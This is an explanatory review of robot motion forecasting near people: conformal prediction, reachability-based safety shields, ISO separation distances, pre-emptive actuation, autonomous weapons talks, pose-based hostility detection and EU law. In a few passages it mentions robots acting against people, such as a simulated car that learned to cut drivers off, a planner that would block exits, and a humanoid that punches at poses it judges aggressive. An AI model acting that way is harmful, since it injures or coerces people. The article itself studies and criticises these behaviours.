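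Strict guarantees need many recordings. A failure rate of at most one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 recordings. With fewer, the radius would have to be larger than any recorded error, so the formula makes it infinite. A plan that covers many moments also has to divide its allowed failure rate among them. Lindemann and colleagues allowed 5% over 20 moments, or 0.25% for each, so each radius was the fifth-largest of 2,000 errors.

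In their simulation of three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test walks stayed inside every region, although the method guaranteed only 95%. In another, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and broke its safety distance in one run out of 100, when up to five would have been acceptable. Regions this cautious leave the robot less room than it could safely use. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) describes tighter regions, which contained 973 of 1,000 test walks, compared with 984 for the earlier method. It also fixes a more serious fault in the earlier planner, which could find a safe plan to reach its target at the start but none two steps later, a failure similar to the freezing robot problem.

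The 95% guarantee is an average over all encounters. Suppose 95 of every 100 people walk straight on and five lunge sideways. Regions that contain every straight walk and none of the lunges meet the guarantee exactly, but the lunges matter most for safety.

### When people change their behaviour

The proof also assumes that the robot's movements don't change how people move. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively, but it wasn't true of the wheeled robot whose hints made volunteers switch goals. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that regions of a fixed size lose their guarantee when the robot's plans change how people move. For example, if the recordings come from a corridor with no robot, where people strayed at most 30 cm from the forecast, the regions will miss people who step 60 cm aside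 for a robot.

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects the regions as the robot works. After each forecast, it updates the failure rate $\alpha$ that sets the size of the next region:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ sets how fast the method adjusts, and $e_t$ is 1 if the person left the region and 0 if they stayed inside. With a target of 5% and $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha$ by 0.95 percentage points, which enlarges the next region. It takes 19 successes to undo that. Over a long period the miss rate settles near 5%, even if people's behaviour changes.

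But the method adjusts only after a forecast has missed, so it offers little protection to the first people who behave differently. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* also argues that the robot must spend a long time among people before the guarantee is useful. The paper's own method simulates how people would respond to each candidate plan and recalculates the regions to match. The guarantee then depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

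*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that forecast errors in unfamiliar crowds can be much larger in some directions than in others, so it replaces circular regions with ellipses that adapt to recent errors. If forecasts were off by up to 1 m along a person's path but only 0.3 m to the side, an ellipse would cover 30% of the area of a circle with a 1 m radius.

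Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, used reinforcement learning to train a robot to move through crowds, giving it adaptive estimates of uncertainty. In familiar conditions, 96.93% of its runs succeeded, with about a quarter as many collisions as the best earlier methods. Its performance also declined less than theirs when the pedestrians changed speed, followed different rules or walked in groups. The researchers also tested the method on a real robot in sparse and dense crowds and report that it made safe decisions. Still, about three runs in 100 failed even in familiar conditions, which is too many for a machine that could seriously injure someone.

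### Trusting the model less when it errs

A robot can also judge from the person in front of it whether its forecasts deserve trust. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, assume that a person usually walks to one of several known places by the shortest route. The probability of each possible step $u$ is

$$P(u) \propto e^{\beta Q(u)}$$

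where $Q(u)$ is higher for steps that fit the shortest route better. Researchers usually treat $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. A high $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the direct route, and a $\beta$ near zero makes every step about equally likely.

The software considers about ten values of $\beta$ and updates the probability of each as it watches the person walk. For example, suppose the only values are 10 and 0.05, and the person can go straight ($Q=0$) or veer left or right ($Q=-0.3$). The probability of veering left is 4.5% if $\beta$ is 10 and 33% if $\beta$ is 0.05. If the robot starts by giving both values equal probability and the person veers left, the probability of the low value rises to 88%. A second veer raises it to 98%. The forecast then spreads out in all directions and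 the robot leaves more space. The robot's confidence recovers if the person goes back to moving as expected.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. They compared a robot that adjusted its confidence in its model of how people move with one that always trusted the model and one that never did. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adjusting robot generally kept further away and also arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adjusting robot was several seconds faster. The team also flew a small real quadcopter around a walking person.

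The method assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot, and replayed recordings can't test that assumption because the recorded person can't react. The method also underestimates the risk of a whole flight. The planner aimed to keep the chance of collision below 1%, but it checked each moment separately and used the highest figure. If 20 moments each carried an independent 1% risk, the total would be about 18%. The real total would be lower because consecutive moments are far from independent and the robot replans as it flies, but it could still exceed 1%.

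A more basic limit is that the robot's confidence falls only after the person has done something unexpected. That delay is fine when someone is strolling around a spill, but a lunge can be over before the robot has moved. In a later version of the work, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues accept that no model is perfect and that a person can always move unexpectedly.

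### Guarding against everything a person could do

Reachability analysis calculates everywhere a person could physically get to, given a top speed, so it needs no forecast of what they will probably do. With a top speed of 1.6 m/s, a hand can be anywhere within 16 cm of its current position after 0.1 seconds and within 64 cm after 0.4 seconds.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents software called SARA shield. In each control cycle, the software plans one short step of the arm's movement followed by a complete stop. It then calculates where the arm will pass and everywhere each part of the person's body could reach before the stop ends. If these areas never overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, it carries out the stop checked in the previous cycle. Because the arm starts from rest and never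 takes a step without a checked stop to follow it, it can always stop in time as long as the method's assumptions hold.

Avoiding all contact this way is slow, so SARA shield also allows contact that is too gentle to hurt. For a blunt part of the robot, the limit is 0.49 joules against a free hand and 0.11 joules against the face. If a sharp edge could trap the hand against a table, the limit is 0.02 joules. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg could move at no more than 0.5 m/s for a free hand, 0.23 m/s for the face and 0.1 m/s for the trapped hand. The software applies the stricter limits for trapping only when it finds that the arm could trap part of the body.

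The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot arm. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the arm would have completed under different safety methods.

| Method | Share of movement completed (blunt tool) |
| --- | --- |
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
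| Stop at the last moment that avoids all contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On a real arm working beside a person, SARA shield completed 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for the method that avoids all contact. In tests with a clamping sensor, no measured force exceeded its limit.

These results depend on the speed limit of 1.6 m/s and on knowing the person's pose to within a fixed error, which the researchers ensured with motion capture. Hands can move faster. A smooth 60 cm reach that takes 500 ms averages 1.2 m/s but peaks at about 2.25 m/s. In the middle 200 ms, the hand covers about 40 cm, while the 1.6 m/s limit allows for only 32 cm. Raising the limit would make the arm stop or slow more often.

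### The separation distance

Industrial safety rules use much the same reasoning. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, got new editions of both its parts in 2025, the first since 2011. They take in most of an earlier specification on robots that work beside people, including its formula for how far apart a moving robot and a person must stay if the robot is to stop before contact:

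$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T_r$ is the robot's latency, and $T_s$ is its stopping time. The table shows an example with a person walking at 1.6 m/s, an arm moving at 1 m/s, a latency of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $v_h(T_r + T_s)$ | the person's movement until the arm is still | 0.64 m |
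| $v_r T_r$ | the arm's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | the arm's movement while braking steadily | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | how far someone can reach past the sensor's boundary before it detects them | extra |
| $Z_d$ | error in the person's measured position | extra |
| $Z_r$ | error in the robot's own position | extra |

The first three terms add up to 0.89 m, and the extras can almost double that. A laser scanner near the floor detects legs, but a hand may be an arm's length in front of them, so the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which covers the placement of such sensors, adds at least 0.85 m.

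Slowing down shortens the distance considerably. At 0.5 m/s with the same braking strength, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and the three terms add up to 0.49 m. It therefore helps to slow down even on weak evidence, because the robot can then safely work closer to the person even if the alarm is real.

### Can a forecast shorten the distance?

The person's movement makes up 0.64 m of the 0.89 m. If a network could establish that the worker would stand still, the arm could come within 0.25 m of them. But if the worker then walked towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the two would collide after about 0.1 seconds, just as the arm began to brake.

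The standard makes no allowance for such a forecast, and its formula has no term for what the person intends. A system may use the person's measured speed, but it has to assume that their speed and direction will then change in whatever way closes the gap fastest. Without a measurement, the formula assumes the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. To replace those assumptions, a learned forecast would have to count as part of the safety system and meet the same reliability requirements as the emergency stop or the light curtain. Neither part of ISO 10218 explains how to show that a neural network meets them.

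The closest attempt is the two-camera pipeline that Thumm and colleagues built in 2026. It replaces SARA shield's assumption that people can move at full speed in any direction with forecast regions for 13 joints. Each region is calibrated by conformal prediction to contain its joint with a nominal probability of 99.99%. The median region was 7.6 times smaller in volume than one based on the 2 m/s speed limit from ISO 13855, equivalent to shrinking a sphere's radius from about 55 cm to 28 cm. But the forecast regions missed the person's true position about 30 times more often, in 1.6 cases per 10,000 compared with 5 per million.

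A wrong forecast is dangerous only if the robot's arm is where the person turns out to be. Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed forecasts at 265 billion random positions and orientations around a simulated robot, and only four led to contact during a movement that the software had approved. From this they calculated a rate of less than 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just inside the limit of one per million hours that such robots commonly have to meet. When they used the network's own uncertainty estimates without conformal calibration, the rate was about 17,000 times higher, at roughly 1.6 failures per 100 hours.

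This is strong work, but the bound rests on data with little variety. The calibration recordings came from half of one actor's movements, and the test recordings came from one other actor. The researchers also removed movements faster than 2 m/s from the test because the method they were comparing against assumes people don't move that fast, so the bound doesn't cover a sudden grab. The bound also assumes that one person is nearby and is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. Thumm and colleagues say the bound is necessary for certification but not sufficient, partly because their system has no backup hardware. In every test on a real arm, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't say how many tests they ran.

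The forecasting pipeline takes about 66 ms per cycle, more than half of it spent checking whether the image is too unfamiliar to trust. When the person and the arm are approaching each other at 2.6 m/s, an extra 66 ms adds 17 cm to the separation distance, which would use up much of the 27 cm that the smaller regions save.

For now, a forecast is more useful outside the safety system. The planner can use it to route the arm away from where the worker will probably reach, while separate software enforces the full safety distance between them regardless of the forecast. A wrong forecast then causes an unnecessary stop or detour, not an injury. A good forecast still speeds up the work because the arm stops less often.

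### What the law will require

European law will soon make it harder to put a learned forecast inside the safety system. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess, before sale, safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves. Most motion forecasters are trained before sale and don't change afterward, and it is unclear whether the rule covers them.

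The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Manufacturers must consider the psychological stress of sharing a space with a machine. This requirement could matter for robots that anticipate people, since volunteers in the connector trial felt less safe with the arms that inferred their intentions.

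### Why a humanoid can't just cut power

All of these methods assume that the robot can reach a safe state when something goes wrong. An arm bolted to the floor can do this easily because its brakes lock when the power goes off. A humanoid stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. If it loses power while leaning forward five degrees, it hits the floor about a second later. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m releases about 550 joules, which is more than 300 times SARA shield's limit for blunt contact with the chest. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy.

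A walking humanoid may also need another step or two to stop, and those steps may take it towards the person it's trying to avoid. Squatting or sitting down in a controlled way is safer, but it requires working sensors, computers and motors, and the robot may be stopping because one of those has failed. Cardona and colleagues describe a common design in which the software satisfies balance first and controls the arms' interaction with people only as far as balance allows. If a robot starts to topple while helping someone out of a chair, this design favours staying upright over being gentle.

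Longer stops also increase the separation distance. If a humanoid walking at 1 m/s needs a full second to come to a stable halt, with the same latency of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives 2.36 m before the extra margins. People would also have to stay clear of the area it could fall into. An early forecast is therefore more useful to a humanoid than to an arm, because the humanoid takes longer to stop.

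ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively on legs or wheels. The standard will have to define a safe stop for a machine that falls over when switched off.

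## What can go wrong for people when the forecast is right?

Separation distances and conformal regions protect people from a robot that has misjudged them, but do much less for someone whose next move it has judged correctly. That person can still be worse off if the robot acts before they have finished deciding, or if its owner wants to stop or hurt them.

### Movements people would have cancelled

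People often cancel movements they have prepared. *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Mirabella, 2012) gives the example of someone about to cross a road who stops mid-step because a car appears. A device that detected the preparation for that step would have been correct. If it had also moved the leg to save time, it would have put the person in front of the car.

This is why Blankertz and colleagues warn against letting a signal like the one in the EEG duel trigger any critical action. The machine saves time by acting during the person's last chance to reconsider. A better detector doesn't solve this. Suppose a detector recognises every prepared movement and never raises a false alarm, and people cancel one prepared movement in ten. A machine that acts on every detection will still carry out the one in ten that the person would have cancelled.

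Acting early also prevents anyone from checking whether the forecast was right. The duel's researchers could check the computer's early forecasts only because the red light sometimes stayed off. A robot that always steps in has no such trials, so no one can tell from its log which people would have stopped by themselves.

Some devices already move a person's body before they would move it themselves, by sending a current through the skin to contract a muscle. In *Demonstrating preemptive reaction*, Nishida, Kasahara and Lopes (2019) stimulated people 160 ms after a visual signal. This sped up their reactions by 80 ms, and they kept some sense that the movement was their own. But the current comes on a timer, whether or not the person wants to move. If a red light means "don't press" and someone correctly decides to keep still, their finger will press anyway.

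In *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the device instead waits until electrodes detect the first activity in a finger muscle, then stimulates that muscle about 0.3 ms later. People reacted about 23 ms sooner than without help, because a muscle contracts faster under the current than under the person's own control. They also kept their sense of agency in a test where they had to choose between pressing and holding still. Leaving the decision with the person therefore gives up roughly 57 of the 80 ms, though the 23 and 80 ms figures come from different set-ups. Even this device may sometimes override its user, because the current could turn the small muscle burst of a cancelled press into an actual press.

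Another option is to let the person stop the machine partway. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* discusses this for implants that turn brain activity into speech. Someone who texts with word prediction can reject a suggestion, but continuous speech has no pause in which to do so, so the user would need a separate command to halt it. Such a command helps only if the person can give it before the action ends. A robot arm that reaches a bin in 300 ms would be most of the way there before anyone could press a stop button.

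### Braking and falling

Emergency braking is the best argument for acting early anyway. According to Blankertz and colleagues, about a second can easily pass between a driver first seeing a danger and braking effectively, even if the driver decided to brake several hundred milliseconds earlier. Reading the driver's brain and leg muscles might save 130 ms of that delay. At 100 km/h, with braking at 8 m/s², a car that would have stopped just short of an obstacle hits it at about 28 km/h if it starts braking 130 ms later.

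A driver who has prepared to brake may realise that steering around the obstacle is better, but this is more difficult if the car has already braked hard. Blankertz and colleagues mention a milder use of the signal, tightening the seat belts, which would barely affect a driver who changes their mind.

Nobody decides to fall, but people often save themselves from a stumble with a quick step, and a robot that grabbed them too early could block it. It might also grab someone who was bending down to tie a shoe. A sensible design would move the robot's arms near the person on weak evidence, and grab only when the person could no longer recover alone.

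In both cases, acting early is easy to defend because the person would almost certainly want the outcome, whatever they were about to do. A forecast of their movement can't establish that, because it estimates what they will do, not what they would agree to have done to them.

### When the forecaster is an opponent

A robot can also forecast people in order to catch or attack them, and the better its forecast, the worse off they are. The simulated car learned to pull in front of a driver to slow them down, and a similar planner rewarded for keeping someone in a building would learn to block the exits. There seems to be no public evidence that security or police robots do this today.

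The evidence on weapons is stronger, though it is mostly about whether a person or a machine selects the target and steers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), citing the Guardian, describes some drones in the Russia–Ukraine war as semi-autonomous, with AI taking over control for the final approach.

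Campaigners claim more than that. In the joint statement, Amnesty's Carolyn Horn refers to growing reports that autonomous weapons are already being tested and deployed. Activists quoted in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, say that drones able to strike independently are already in use in some conflict zones, though not widely. None of this shows that any weapon forecasts how a person will try to escape, because a drone can follow a moving target by reacting quickly, just as Sony's robot follows a ball.

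Anticipation would still matter especially for soldiers trying to surrender. The laws of war forbid attacking someone who has clearly shown that they intend to surrender, but showing it takes time. For the first half-second, a soldier who drops a rifle and starts to raise their hands may look much like one reaching for something. A weapon that acts on the most likely forecast could attack before a soldier has time to surrender, even if its forecasts are right about nearly everyone.

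### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will develop it and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

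Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. But in October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a vote of a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto.

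The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its president, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, argued for human control before the UN Security Council on 24 November. The ICRC objects to unpredictable weapons because, unlike a bullet, they have no distinct path that the user can foresee. If such a weapon could forecast people well, its targets would be easier to predict than the weapon itself.

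### Reading hostility from a pose

A robot meant to protect people may also need to judge whether someone is about to attack. Bao, Pan and colleagues (2025) give an early example in *Hierarchical Intention-Aware Expressive Motion Generation for Humanoid Robots*. They connected the G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall, to GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images as well as text. The model uses camera images, and sometimes a spoken or written instruction, to assign the person's pose to a category such as greeting, defensive or aggressive, rate its confidence from 1 to 10, and choose a gesture for the robot. When someone made fists and took up a boxing stance, the robot responded with a punch or a block, which the researchers call protective motions.

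The model classified all 15 aggressive poses correctly. But the people were acting, so the result shows only that it can recognise a boxing stance, which is much easier than recognising that someone intends to hit. People also raise their fists when they are joking, frightened or in an exercise class.

The robot's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. For supportive gestures, such as raising both arms in celebration, it was right in only 5 of 8 cases, with an average confidence of 8.75. For aggressive poses, it was right every time, with an average confidence of 8.13. The robot switches to a cautious gesture only when its confidence is 4 or lower, and its confidence never fell that low for supportive gestures.

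False alarms matter most here, but the published results include little data on them. The model misclassified 10 of the 56 non-aggressive poses, but the results don't show how many of those it called aggressive. Even if it called none of them aggressive, a sample of 56 can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. If the rate were 1%, and one in 10,000 people who approach the robot meant to attack, the robot would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attacker.

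The model did worse on ten harder cases with dim light or partly hidden bodies, getting 4 right from images alone and 9 when it also had language input. GPT-4o took about four seconds on average to respond, and once almost 12, so this robot couldn't act before people did. Someone who raised their fists as a joke and then lowered them might still get punched. A faster model would fix that delay but leave the person less time to show that they were joking.

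More accurate labelling doesn't solve the deeper problem that outward signs are only loosely tied to emotions. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed studies of faces and found that angry people scowl only about 30% of the time and that people also scowl for other reasons. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. One rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally.

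Those studies are about faces, and there is less evidence on how software judges bodies. But people's own judgments of bodies are biased. *Racial Bias in Judgments of Physical Size and Formidability* (Wilson, Hugenberg and Rule, 2017) found that people saw young Black men as larger and more capable of harm than young white men of the same size. If people with this bias label the training data, a model can learn it and then score well on a test they also labelled.

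Bao and colleagues' system also tended to choose friendlier gestures for people it had met before, and more cautious ones for unfamiliar or ambiguous movements. That's harmless in a robot that greets visitors, but it could lead a guard robot to treat people as more suspicious if they move unusually, for example because of a tremor.

### Supervising a machine that acts first

A common answer to all of this is to have a person supervise the robot and step in when necessary, but supervisors are slow. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average. The robot arm with 20 ms of latency and a 300 ms movement could finish eight movements in that time.

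If the supervisor has to approve each action, the robot needs a forecast early enough to cover the supervisor's response time as well as its own:

$$\text{lead time} > T_{\text{person}} + L + M$$

If a person needs 2.7 seconds to approve an action and the arm needs 0.32 seconds to act, the robot has to forecast about three seconds ahead. Forecasts of body movement are off by about 11 cm after one second, so requiring approval means relying on much less accurate forecasts. If an action only works within half a second, the person has no time to approve it.

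Supervisors also tend to stop checking. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments in which people missed the failures of automated systems, particularly when they had other tasks to do. Both experts and novices did this, and practice didn't prevent it. One example is the safety driver in the Uber test car who was looking at a phone. Another comes from 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A US Defense Science Board task force later reported that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

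People find it harder to supervise a robot as it gets better. A supervisor who corrects it ten times a day will watch it, but one who corrects it once a year probably won't be watching when the correction is needed. People can keep more control by deciding beforehand where the robot may operate, how hard it may push and which actions it may never take on a forecast alone.

Better forecasts could also help here, if engineers use the extra time to consult the person. A robot that correctly predicts a worker's next step five seconds ahead has time to ask, "Shall I fetch the bracket?" and wait for an answer.

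### What the robot has to record

A robot has to watch people to forecast what they will do. Bao and colleagues' robot captures three images every 0.7 seconds, keeps a history of its exchanges with people, and relies on a commercial online service to interpret them. A motion forecaster such as siMLPe needs less data, 66 coordinates per frame, but at 25 frames per second that adds up to about 47.5 million numbers in an eight-hour shift.

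How long the robot keeps its records of people's movements matters a great deal. Motion forecasting needs about the last two seconds, so the software could delete everything older. Forecasting from habit needs weeks or months of records, which an employer might want for other reasons. A record of every reach a worker makes would also show how often they pause, when they tire, and perhaps that they have developed a tremor.

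### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates several of these uses directly. This table gives the main rules.

| Use | Rule | Main exception | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | banned | medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | banned | support for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime | 2 February 2025 |
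| Recognising emotions elsewhere | allowed, with the duties for high-risk systems | varies | 2 December 2027 |

The last date was August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

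The workplace ban on emotion recognition may extend beyond emotions. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* adds that the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to intentions too, and that biometric data can include body postures and movements. Read literally, the ban could cover a robot arm that infers from a worker's reach which bin they want.

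The ban probably isn't meant for that. The Act's preamble excludes merely detecting obvious gestures and movements unless the system uses them to infer emotions, and the owner of an arm that forecasts a reach to avoid a collision can also claim the safety exception. A robot that labels a colleague "aggressive" is much closer to what the ban targets. Its owner could also claim the exception, but the guidelines limit it to protecting life and health, so it wouldn't cover watching staff for signs of theft. The guidelines are not legally binding, a Commission official told Reuters, and the courts could read the Act differently.

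The ban doesn't cover tools that infer emotions without biometric data, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, and it doesn't protect customers or passers-by. Such uses may still be illegal under other laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the EU's data protection regulation as an example.

The ban on predicting crime is narrow. It stops police from rating someone as a likely burglar based "solely" on their personality or background. A security robot that forecasts a punch from the way a person's arm is moving uses more than a profile, so the ban probably doesn't apply to it. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An autonomous weapon that forecast its target's movements would instead be subject to the existing laws of war and to any rules the Geneva talks produce by 2028.
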